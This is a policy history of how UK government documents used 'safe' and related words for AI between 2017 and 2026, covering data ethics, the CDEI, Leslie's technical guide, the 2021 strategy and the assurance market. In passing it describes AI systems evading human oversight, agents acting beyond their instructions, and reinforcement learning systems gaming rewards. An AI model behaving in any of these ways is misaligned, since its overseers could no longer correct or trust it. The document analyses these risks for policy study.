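# What UK government documents have meant by AI safety, 2017 to 2026

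## The documents, the institutions and the several senses of "safe"

Since 2017 successive UK governments have set out their policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in strategies, white papers, ministerial statements and the joint declarations of international summits. "Safe" and "safety" recur in these texts, but ministers have used the words to mean different things. In 2017 Theresa May's government promised to lead the world in "safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence", a line quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, making "the safety of the British public" the priority and calling for machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge". Between those dates the government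 founded an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute, in February 2025 (AISI under either name).

A new word in a government document may reflect a new policy, a new label for an old policy, or the ordinary vocabulary of a different kind of document. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what the documents are, who issues them and what people outside government mean by "safe".

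### Kinds of document, and how far each binds

Many of the more important documents are Command Papers. *Command Papers* in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, defines these as papers that the government thinks will interest Parliament but that no statute requires it to present. The name comes from the phrase "by Command of His Majesty" on the title page, though in practice a minister presents them. According to the National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper*, the series usually includes white papers, green papers (proposals for consultation), major strategies, and government responses to consultations. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced its new institute, is Command Paper 960. A Command Paper number is a sign that ministers thought a document important, but it gives the document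 no legal force.

A white paper sets out ministers' proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill attached, as UK Parliament's *White Papers* explains. The legislation may never follow. The AI white paper of March 2023 gave existing regulators five principles to apply, beginning with "safety, security and robustness". Later UK government guidance described the principles as voluntary and left regulators to decide how to consider them. A strategy is looser still, with no fixed form. Ministers use it to state aims and list actions, for which they are politically accountable.

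A consultation response often reveals more than the document it follows, because ministers have to restate their position after people have objected to it. Under the government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, which have no legal force, departments should give the number of responses, explain how these informed the policy, and publish within 12 weeks or say why they cannot.

Ministers use written statements to put the day-to-day business of government on the official record (UK Parliament, *Written ministerial statements*). In one such statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons on 12 October 2026 about new work on AI risks. Much of the statement concerned plans the government was still developing or considering, and a plan in a written statement creates no legal duty to carry it out.

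Summit declarations and communiqués are not law, though they seem like it because several governments write them together. Before ratifying a treaty, the government must normally lay it before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can delay ratification, in principle indefinitely. None of this applies to non-binding instruments, which include the AI summit texts. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* describes such instruments as making political rather than legal commitments. The government need not even notify Parliament of them, and the House has no established route for debating them.

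None of these documents can by itself oblige a company to do anything. To compel companies, ministers need legislation such as the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces.

### Six prime ministers and their departments

Four Conservative and two Labour prime ministers have held office in the period, and responsibility for AI has moved twice.

| Prime minister | In office | Where AI policy sat |
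|---|---|---|
| Theresa May | July 2016 to July 2019 | Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy; Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Boris Johnson | July 2019 to September 2022 | The same two departments, with a joint Office for Artificial Intelligence |
| Liz Truss | September to October 2022 | The same |
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 to July 2024 | The same until February 2023, then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
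| Keir Starmer | July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT |
| Andy Burnham | From July 2026 | Cabinet Office for AI strategy and AISI; other functions in two further departments |

Under May, the digital and culture department worked on two projects that used "safe" in different ways and, at the time, had little in common besides the department. It set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body on the responsible use of data and AI, with the business department. In April 2019, it and the Home Office proposed a regulator for harmful material online.

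Sunak brought AI, digital policy and science together in DSIT, and Burnham dissolved it. Under *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet of July 2026, AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and online safety to the digital and culture department, whose task is to "keep people safe online". Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, objected that AI is "an expansive and ill-defined policy area" which DSIT had been able to consider as a whole. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, doubted that the minister for AI would oversee much of this area day to day. The split helps to distinguish two senses of "safe", because the people who keep users safe online and the people who test advanced models now work for different ministers. Their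 work still overlaps, since according to Narayan's written statement the digital and culture department is to work with AISI on how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

Departmental names can mislead about dates. Ritchie and colleagues cite DSIT as one of the issuers of a policy paper published in July 2022, seven months before the department existed, presumably because the department later took over the web page.

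### What a safety engineer means by "safe"

People who certify aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants use "safe" in a fairly settled way. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) draws on this tradition, called safety science, to define a system as safe if it is free from, or does not cause, unacceptable risk of harm.

Each part of that definition limits what "safety" means. Harm means harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. "Unacceptable" implies that some risk always remains, so somebody has to judge how much is tolerable, and the answer differs between industries. Safety also depends on the setting, so a system that is safe in one use may be dangerous in another. Fearnley and Habli do not present this as the only definition in the field, but it dominates in industry, and IEC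 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, relies on it. Traditional safety management deals with accidents, as Habli and McDermid (2024) point out in *AI Safety*, and leaves sabotage to others.

On this definition, software that recommends drug doses in a hospital is unsafe if it produces dangerous overdoses too often. If the hospital gave it patient records without permission, that would be wrong, and perhaps a crime, but it would not make the software less safe.

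### Five other senses

UK documents use the word in at least five further ways.

The sense of "safe" closest to the 2017 promise is the ethical handling of data. In this sense, AI can be unsafe without injuring anyone, because an organisation misuses personal information or a model treats some groups unfairly. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* still uses this sense, treating safety, security and privacy "through an ethical lens".

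"Safe" can also mean that software reliably does what its makers intended, even when the inputs are strange or hostile. The white paper's principle of "safety, security and robustness" tends towards this meaning. This sense is close to the engineer's but not identical, since a program can work reliably and still do harm. Officials have sometimes treated reliability and ethics together. The UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* has a single chapter on "AI ethics and safety", for staff who set governance or manage risk.

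Online safety means protecting people, very often children, from what others post, send or generate. AI may play a large part, through recommendation algorithms or deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), or none at all.

Preventing severe misuse means stopping people from deliberately using AI to do great damage, for instance through cyber attacks. In ordinary English this is a matter of security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that people speak of safety when a thing could be inherently faulty, as in aviation, and of security when they fear an attack. As Fearnley and Habli report, the government's 2023 discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit instead sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and put all three under the heading of safety.

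Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes it as the risk that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". It can happen without an attacker, even when the software is working extremely well. Concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The official definition of that term changed during 2023.

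One document can combine several of these senses. In two paragraphs, Narayan's written statement covers deepfake fraud, "nudification" tools, cyber attacks and agents that "act beyond their instructions".

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli call the spread of "safe" from the engineer's sense to the others "concept creep", meaning the gradual widening of a harm-related word. The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term in 2016 for words such as "trauma" and "bullying", and distinguished two directions of widening.

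A word creeps horizontally when people extend it to a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli give the example of a hiring system that unfairly disadvantages applicants because of race or gender. Writers on AI now count this injustice as a failure of safety, although it lies outside health, property and the environment. A word creeps vertically when people extend it to milder cases of a familiar harm. Safety engineers have long counted severe psychological injury, and AI safety researchers also count a user's anxiety or low mood after long exchanges with a chatbot.

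The two authors also class loss of control as horizontal creep, which is less convincing. A system that escaped control and killed people would harm human health, and that is harm in the ordinary engineering sense. They answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value and meaning. That is a fair point about those losses, but the deadly cases differ from an engineer's ordinary work mainly in their scale and in how speculative they are.

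They take no position on whether this creep in the word's meaning is progress. A broader meaning can draw attention to harms that older methods missed, but it can also overload the people responsible. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency having to prevent discrimination as well as physical injury.

Their paper concerns discourse about AI in general, not UK documents. They cite a few UK texts among academic papers, research institutes' reports and the EU's AI Act, and measure them all against a definition from another discipline, but they do not follow one government's usage through time. This limits what their thesis can explain here. If "safe" already appeared alongside "ethical" in 2017, a UK document that lists bias as a safety risk in 2023 has widened the engineer's concept but may not have widened the government's.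 Creep is also by definition a widening, while an official term can also narrow, or keep its breadth while its contents change.

### How to show that a meaning has changed

Where a document defines "safe", the definition is the most direct evidence of what the word means there. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes legal definitions that extend a term beyond its ordinary meaning from those that narrow it. In a statute, the difference determines what the law covers and what an agency may do. A definition in a policy paper has no such effect, and a minister can use "safe" throughout a strategy without defining it.

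The harms listed alongside "safety" can also show what a document means by the word. If "safety" appears with privacy and consent in one text and with cyber attacks in another, its meaning has probably changed. Such lists are weaker evidence than they look, since ministers often add an example because it is topical and have no plan to act on it.

An explicit exclusion is better evidence of what a document means by safety than silence about a harm, since another department may have been dealing with that harm. The July 2022 policy paper, for example, asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

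The best guide to what "safe" means in a document is usually the mandate of the body involved, meaning who has to do what and with which powers. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government gave its new body the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Neither phrase contains "safety" or "security", so comparing them would have to start from the work they describe.

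Counting words is quicker than any of this, but it can mislead badly. In an invented example, a department writes in 2018, "Safety comes first, and our safety board will check that hospitals share records safely." In 2024 its successor writes, "The safety team will test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and safety staff will advise whether release is safe." Each sentence has three words from the "safe" family, so the count stays the same even though the subject has changed from medical records to chemical weapons. If the successor renames its staff in 2025 and writes, "The security team will test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent," the count falls to zero even though the test is the same.

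Narayan's written statement of 12 October 2026 deals with loss of control, model testing and incidents involving AI agents, but it never uses the noun "safety". In a speech at Imperial College the same day, the minister called "safety" a non-negotiable priority. The policy had not changed between the two texts, but the statement was a formal notice to Parliament and the speech was written for a live audience. A fair comparison across the years therefore has to compare statements with statements and speeches with speeches.

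## "Safe and ethical" data use, 2017 to 2020

The promise to lead the world in "safe and ethical" AI came out of a plan for economic growth. In a review for Theresa May's government, reported on 15 October 2017, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the AI company BenevolentAI, made 18 recommendations for building up Britain's AI industry. *AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, summarises them as dealing with skills, wider adoption of AI, research capacity and the proper and secure use of data.

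Machine learning systems need many examples to learn from, but the holders of some of the most useful data, such as hospital records, cannot simply publish it. Hall and Pesenti proposed "data trusts", in which the organisations sharing data agree on each party's rights and duties towards it. These agreements guard against the exposure or misuse of personal information, which may make people refuse to share any more.

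Ministers replied to the review in the *Industrial Strategy* (2017), a white paper published on 27 November. It focused mainly on productivity and made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges", beside clean growth, transport and an ageing population. Ministers promised to lead the world in "safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence". The rest of the sentence, which the Lords committee quoted, gives the purpose as offering "confidence and clarity to citizens and business", so that citizens would trust organisations with their data and businesses would know what they could do with it.

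The *AI Sector Deal* of April 2018 was an agreement between the UK government and industry to support AI, worth up to £0.95 billion. Its text, which officials last updated in May 2019, makes a slightly narrower promise than before. Ministers now wanted to lead in "the safe and ethical use of data", a phrase that leaves out AI, and they coupled this with stronger cybersecurity. The deal also refers to "safe, secure and equitable data transfer" through data trusts, and to "safe, ethical and ground-breaking innovation", which the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was to ensure. It does not define "safe" in any of these places.

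One passage does use "safe" as an engineer would. The government and industry planned to fund robots for offshore energy, nuclear sites, space and deep mines, to support "safer working practices" there. The AI is meant to protect people from dangerous surroundings, and the passage does not discuss whether the robots themselves might be dangerous.

### The Lords on "mundane" risks, and the government's reply

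The Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, after a nine-month inquiry that included a session in which its thirteen members learned to program a neural network. They concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were unrealistic. They had discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but judged the real risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

The committee meant, among other things, that software trained on old decisions would repeat the prejudices in them, that people could not find out why a system had turned them down, and that a few large companies held most of the data. It also worried about jobs. It was unsure who would be liable when a system made a harmful mistake in assessing a mortgage application, diagnosing a patient or driving a car, and asked that the Law Commission look into it.

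Its reason for setting superintelligence aside was partly technical. The members distinguished narrow AI, which performs particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence, which would match or surpass the whole range of human intellectual abilities. They saw rapid progress in narrow AI but "little to no progress" in general intelligence, citing written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Other witnesses told them that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems. Many of these witnesses worked in AI or close to it, and some also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. They therefore had an interest in calming the public, though they may well have been right about the technology.

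The committee was more careful about public trust than some of its witnesses. It recommended that the government build confidence in AI while also explaining its risks, without promoting an entirely positive view. It had heard from people who thought some uses of AI would not deserve trust.

The committee's main example of how trust could be lost was health records. The Royal Free London hospital trust had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients for work on Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner found that the hospital had broken data protection law. The committee wrote that there must be no repeat, because public trust in the "safe and secure use of their data" was essential to AI in medicine. "Safe" here describes what happens to the records, not whether a diagnosis is right or a patient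 comes to harm.

In the June 2018 *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report*, ministers agreed that technology in hospitals must keep patient data "safe and secure". The best-known British failure of "safe" AI in these years, Streams, was a data protection case, and ministers pointed out that the software did not use AI. They accepted, though, that the lessons applied to AI.

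In reply, the government said it would build trust mostly through new institutions (CDEI, an AI Council of outside experts and an Office for AI inside Whitehall) and by consulting the public. It wanted "a more constructive narrative around AI" but offered much less on explaining the risks, which was the other half of the recommendation. In the same passage, ministers promised to make Britain "the safest and fairest place to be online", which was the aim of their Digital Charter, a programme of rules for the internet that also included CDEI. Online safety and data ethics were separate projects, but ministers could mention both when asked about trust.

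The committee and the government disagreed about how fully AI systems should have to explain their decisions. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed some uses of deep learning. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent AI, even if that made it somewhat less accurate. The government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter useful AI and so deny patients part of their care. The health department preferred partial explanations, such as how heavily an algorithm weighs each input. Both arguments concern protecting patients, from unaccountable decisions in the committee's case and from worse treatment in the government's, but ministers argued almost entirely in terms of transparency and trust.

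### What ministers asked CDEI to do

The government consulted on its new advisory body in June 2018. In the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), ministers wrote that people, companies and public services needed "clear rules and structures that enable safe and ethical innovation". They warned that without these the public might lose confidence and businesses might hold back. This is their fullest explanation of the purpose of the 2017 promise.

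CDEI would look for gaps in the rules, help industry and regulators agree on good practice, and advise the government on what to do. It would not regulate anything, because ministers thought that existing regulators already covered the sectors where AI was in use. It would not even have the power to demand information from companies, although the consultation raised this as a possibility for later. The consultation proposed six areas of work:

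- targeting, meaning the use of data to influence what people see and buy
- fairness, especially bias that algorithms pick up from past behaviour
- transparency about how a system reaches a decision
- liability when something goes wrong
- access to data
- intellectual property and the ownership of data

Safety is not among them, even though CDEI's mandate was to advise on "safe and ethical innovation". The closest is liability, which concerns who pays after an accident more than how to prevent one.

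"Ethical" was also flexible, since an official could cite ethics for or against a new rule. Ministers argued that over-regulation would hold back improvements to people's lives, so there was "an ethical imperative" not to constrain innovation by accident.

More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Some businesses complained of too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation, while charities and academics doubted that a body so close to industry could challenge bad practice. The UK government responded that November in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), calling ethics and innovation "mutually supporting objectives" and saying that it had made only limited changes.

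Some of those changes mattered. The draft terms of reference gave CDEI the task of "setting high-level ethical principles" for the use of data and AI, which the final terms leave out. The draft also gave it a part in developing legal frameworks for ethical use, but the final terms gave it the narrower task of assessing frameworks for sharing data. CDEI gained a stronger claim on ministers' attention, since they undertook to answer its substantive recommendations within six months and to lay its annual report before Parliament. The phrase "safe and ethical innovation" appears in both versions.

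CDEI began as an advisory committee of the digital and culture department, staffed by civil servants. Ministers intended to establish it in law but never did. Its first two studies, commissioned in the 2018 Budget, were on how companies use data to shape what people see online and on bias in algorithmic decisions. Judging by CDEI's mandate, "safe" in 2018 meant that organisations handled personal data properly, treated people fairly and kept the public's confidence.

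### The Turing Institute's technical account of safety

*Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019) is a guide for people who build or buy AI for public services. In it, David Leslie, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, tried to explain how a civil servant could judge whether a particular system was safe, which none of the earlier material had done. The government drew on the guide for the ethics and safety chapter of its own public sector guidance.

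Leslie treats safety as part of ethics. He asks project teams to follow the principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency, and he puts safety under sustainability. He calls a project sustainable if its effects on the people concerned have been assessed and it is technically sound. He uses "safety" to mean technical soundness, which has four objectives: accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.

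In an invented example, a council receives 10,000 housing benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. It is considering a model that picks out 500 claims for extra checks, which delay payment. Accuracy, in its simplest form, is the share of cases that a system gets right.

| | No model, no claims flagged | Model flags 500 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 150 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 50 |
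| Honest claims delayed | 0 | 350 |
| Share of claims judged correctly | 98% | 96% |

This measure, which favours checking nobody, is plainly the wrong way to decide. Leslie's answer is to weigh different errors by their cost. Suppose each missed fraud costs the council £1,000. If the harm of delaying an honest claim is worth £200, the model's errors cost £120,000, compared with £200,000 for checking nobody, and the council should use it. If the harm is worth £500, the errors cost £225,000 and the council is better off without the model. The two options cost the same when the harm is worth about £430. The claims data cannot show what the harm is worth, because that depends on how much it matters that a family falls behind with the rent. Somebody has to make that moral judgement before the council can say whether the model is accurate enough.

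Reliability means that the system consistently does what its designers intended. The council's model might become unreliable even if nobody changes the software. If rents rise sharply, ordinary claims begin to look like suspicious claims from earlier years, and the model flags more honest people. Engineers call this concept drift, and the remedy is to keep monitoring the system after launch.

Security means protecting the system and its data from attack, so that claimants' details stay private, nobody tampers with the model and staff can still use it. Robustness means that the system keeps working properly in difficult conditions. The council would want to know what happens when a clerk mistypes an income, or when fraudsters discover which answers avoid a check. Leslie also warns about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples used to train a model.

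The model could do well on all four and still be unjust. For example, lone parents might make a tenth of the honest claims but suffer half of the wrongful delays. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, because it depends only on the total number of errors. Leslie covers this problem under fairness, and the claimant's right to an explanation and an appeal under transparency and accountability. Fearnley and Habli's example of concept creep was an unfair hiring system that people had come to describe as unsafe. In Leslie's scheme that system would be unfair, and "safe" would keep a fairly narrow technical meaning.

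His four objectives start from how well the software performs rather than from the harm it might do, so his meaning of safety still differs slightly from a safety engineer's. He relies on the assessment of effects on people to catch a tool that performs perfectly but serves a bad policy, which is one reason ethics and safety depend on each other in his account.

### How well the vocabulary fitted the risks

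These were arguably the right words for their time. The AI in use was narrow, and the complaints that people could document were about personal data, bias and decisions that nobody would explain. A warning about superintelligence would not have helped someone whom a computer had wrongly refused benefits. The Data Protection Act 2018 also gave people rights to know about significant decisions made entirely by automated means and to challenge them, and the Information Commissioner could enforce the Act.

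The exam results of August 2020 were a national example of this. The pandemic had cancelled A-level exams in England, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed, lowering almost 40 per cent of them. After protests from pupils, ministers went back to the teachers' grades. The model was fairly simple and did broadly what its designers intended, so checking only its reliability would not have prevented the trouble. Pupils objected that it judged them by their schools' past results, which is a complaint about fairness. Roger Taylor chaired both Ofqual and CDEI at the time.

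Shortly after the Lords report appeared, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) criticised the way the report had set superintelligence aside, and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking as someone who took the danger seriously. The committee knew of his warnings. In SCL's *AI*, an article for a society of technology lawyers, a committee member described the background to the inquiry and quoted Hawking's view that AI could end the human race.

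The committee also learned of dangers that were both serious and near-term. It cited a February 2018 report in which 26 experts warned about malicious uses of AI, including automated email fraud. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge told members that countries racing to build better AI might disregard safety and ethics. The committee proposed five principles for an AI code, listed in UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). One was that AI should never have "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

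Ministers did little with this part of the report. The committee had complained that Britain defined an autonomous weapon differently from other countries, as a system able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and that this risked leading the country through a "semantic haze" into danger. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the definition. When the committee asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019, ministers listed the institutions they were setting up. On harm from AI errors, they said that "remedial action should be undertaken", which is sensible for a wrongly refused mortgage but would be of little help after a catastrophe.

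Ministers did not rule out severe risks. CDEI's terms of reference required it to scan the horizon for new technologies, and the consultation mentioned longer-term issues that might need early action. In a Lords debate of November 2018, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister agreed with the astronomer Lord Rees that it would be rash to predict the next 20 years, and wanted Britain ready for "a whole range of possibilities". But the government did not say which possibilities, and no public body had to study loss of control or very large-scale misuse.

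Leslie came nearest to naming one when he listed misdirected behaviour in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards, among the threats to robustness. The system may find a way to score well that its designers did not want, and do damage in the process. Later writers on loss of control worry about the same problem in far more capable systems. In 2019, Leslie treated it as something for a project team to check, along with mistyped data and changing rents.

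The committee's description of the technology was reasonable for 2018. Its reasoning from the current state of research to what deserved attention was weaker, because the government was planning for decades that it admitted it could not foresee. CDEI's remit could have included a line on severe risks without taking anything away from its work on bias or privacy. In December 2025, when a peer asked about the risks of superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously" and said that the AI Security Institute was gathering the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

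## "Trustworthy" and "responsible" AI in the strategies of 2021 and 2022

In September 2021, Boris Johnson's government published a ten-year plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy* (Command Paper 525). It aimed for more British discoveries, the greatest possible growth from AI, and "the most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance in the world". In 2017 ministers had promised to lead in "safe and ethical" use of AI. The 2021 strategy still used that phrase, but mostly about the government's own use of AI, and ministers now preferred "trusted" and "trustworthy" for the wider economy.

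### Where ministers used each word

The strategies use "trustworthy" mainly when discussing products, investment and technical standards. Ministers wanted Britain to be "the most trustworthy jurisdiction for the development and use of AI", protecting the public while raising confidence and investment. They planned to make AI products trustworthy by supporting AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying systems so that others can justifiably rely on them. They would also promote technical standards, which are usually voluntary and developed through a process led by industry.

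These standards were to build in "accuracy, reliability, security, and other facets of trust". David Leslie's 2019 guide for the public sector had listed the same three qualities, along with robustness, as the objectives of AI safety, so the technical content had hardly changed, although it was now described as part of trust.

Ministers came closest to a definition when they wrote about finding out whether systems are "safe, fair or are otherwise trustworthy". Here, safety is one of several qualities that make a system trustworthy. "Trustworthy" was also the usual word abroad. Britain took part in an expert group on implementing trustworthy AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

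Ministers did not define "responsible", which describes how people behave more than what a system is like. They planned to promote responsible development of AI abroad "according to democratic norms and the rule of law", and UK public bodies were to buy AI responsibly. Of the three words, "responsible" is the most closely tied to public values.

"Safe" appears in passages about the state's own use of AI. The government planned to set an example in "safe and ethical deployment", update Leslie's guide, and speed up the safe adoption of AI in the health service. The word also appears, with a different meaning, in a short passage on long-term risk.

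### Non-aligned artificial general intelligence

In that passage ministers wrote that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at or above human level, which the Lords committee had discussed in 2018. Ministers did not explain "non-aligned", which AI researchers use for a system that pursues goals other than those its designers or users want. This is more dangerous in AGI than in a simpler program, because a system as capable as its supervisors might pursue a wrong goal so well that they could not stop it.

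Ministers conceded elsewhere in the strategy that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but wrote that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government cited as evidence *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and an article in *Technology Review*. Where it stated its aim of steering AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction", it also cited a paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

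The Lords committee had set superintelligence aside partly because it saw little progress towards general intelligence. Ministers in 2021 said that their first concern was the systems already in use, and they did not claim that AGI was close. They recalled that the great promises of AI had always remained "about 20 years away", but they treated uncertainty about the date as a reason to keep watch, which was a better argument for a ten-year plan than the committee's.

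They also distinguished "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". In the second phrase, "unsafe" describes the AI, so the danger doesn't require an attacker. This is close to what later documents call loss of control.

Three actions followed:

- Within six months, the government would set up horizon scanning to make itself more aware of AI safety.
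- The Office for AI would coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risks across government, including whether officials had enough technical expertise.
- Over a year or more, officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on catastrophic risks.

The last of these is worded differently in two places. In the summary of actions, officials are to learn what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the chapter on governance, they are to learn "how to anticipate and prevent" such risks, with no mention of advancing AI.

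All three tasks were to gather information. They had no budget of their own and gave nobody the power to inspect a model. The only legal powers ministers mentioned in the passage were their powers to screen investments under the National Security and Investment Act. Still, the Office for AI was now responsible for studying this danger, which no public body had been in 2018.

### How trust becomes a service

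Ministers relied on assurance for ordinary AI products. CDEI, which was set up to advise on "safe and ethical innovation", published their plan for it in December 2021. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* described how companies might buy and sell evidence about AI.

In an extended version of the roadmap, CDEI begins by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. A system is trustworthy if it deserves trust. People may be harmed if they trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or miss out on the benefits if they refuse one that does. The aim is "justified trust", where people rely on a system because they have good evidence about it. Someone therefore has to find out whether the system works properly and tell people who cannot check it themselves.

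Suppose, in an invented example, that a software company sells a retailer a program for ranking job applications. On CDEI's scheme, the evidence would pass between them like this:

| Who | What they need | What they supply |
|---|---|---|
| The software company | Clear standards and rules to build to | Evidence for the retailer that the program meets them |
| The retailer's managers | That evidence, before they use the program | Evidence of compliance for their board, staff and regulators |
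| Recruiters using the program | An understanding of what results to expect | An explanation for applicants |
| Applicants | Enough information to exercise their rights | Nothing |
| An independent assessor | Agreed standards and reliable information about the program | A judgement that the others can understand |

The retailer cannot rely on the software company's word alone, because the company wants to make a sale. The retailer's managers probably lack the skills to test the program, so they pay an outside assessor to do it.

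CDEI modelled this assessment on the accountancy audit, which has five elements: three parties (the one responsible for the subject, the assessor and the user of the assessment), a subject that can be measured, criteria to measure it against, sufficient evidence, and a conclusion. The assessor might compare how often the program recommends men and women, check the difference against an agreed limit, and report whether the program passes. Standards bodies would help agree the criteria, and accreditation bodies would check that assessors were competent.

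By this point, trust had become something one company could sell to another. The technology minister, Chris Philp, welcomed assurance as "a market-based complement to more formal regulation" and foresaw a multi-billion-pound industry. CDEI compared it to the British cyber security industry, which in 2019 employed 43,000 people full-time and was worth almost £4 billion to the country. It hoped for a "thriving and effective" assurance market within five years, by December 2026. A year later, CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) called assurance a key part of "light-touch and pro-innovation governance".

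The weakness, which CDEI acknowledged, is that the companies paying for the checks may not want thorough ones. A company could commission only the tests that improve its reputation, which CDEI called "ethics washing", or keep assessors away from its model and data to protect trade secrets. An assessor who certified a system without an agreed standard might give buyers false confidence. CDEI noted that even mature assurance systems fail, as when Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests, or when rating agencies gave their highest grade to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 crash.

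CDEI proposed setting clearer requirements and holding organisations to account for meeting them. This makes the market depend on regulators more than the minister's phrase suggests. Unless a rule requires the retailer to test for bias, it may pay only to test whether the program saves time.

### What official guidance asked for by 2026

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) analysed 37 official documents on checking AI in public services, 19 from UK-level government and public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, all current in late October 2026. For each passage, Yorke recorded who had to do what, whether it was legally binding, and what would follow from a breach. An AI system helped sort the passages, and Yorke checked every entry.

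Yorke first ran an experiment to learn what such guidance ought to cover. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but 24.3 per cent of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. When Yorke excluded these disputed questions, the accuracy of the default set-up rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although no labels changed. A public body could therefore report a much better score for the same tool by leaving out the hard cases.

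Yorke also tried a rule that sends doubtful answers to a human reviewer. Depending on the set-up, it would have flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of answers, although the method used to extract confidence scores may explain part of this variation. A promise that a person will check uncertain results means little unless readers know which results that person will see.

The UK documents, like the EU ones, expect or recommend that organisations test AI before use, monitor it, retest it after changes and have people review outputs where the stakes are high. They mostly leave open what to measure and what result is good enough. The government's *AI Playbook* calls for public bodies to find objective measures but prescribes none. A testing framework gives an illustrative threshold of reviewers accepting more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs. Public audit offices recommend running the same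 prompt several times but do not specify how much disagreement is acceptable. Yorke found no passage specifically about the gain in accuracy from dropping disputed cases.

This is quite different from the chain of evidence that CDEI had set out. The UK documents emphasise public bodies checking their own use of AI, while the EU's AI Act puts substantial duties on the companies that provide it. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. On the UK's transparency template, a public body may leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. A council might therefore have to justify relying on a tool that its supplier has told it very little about.

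Yorke warns that the contrast arises partly because much of the UK material is guidance, while the AI Act is law. The study covers what the documents require of public services, so it cannot show whether officials do these checks or whether CDEI's private market developed on time.

### Did ministers treat AI's spread as inevitable?

Some critics object to the strategy's language more than to any one policy in it. In *The UK's National AI Strategy*, Critch used discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording makes some choices look natural and hides others. Critch argues that the government presented the spread of AI as inevitable, treated AI as "a solely positive force" and promoted self-regulation by industry. In Critch's view, these choices "depoliticize" AI by making something citizens might contest look like a fact they must adjust to.

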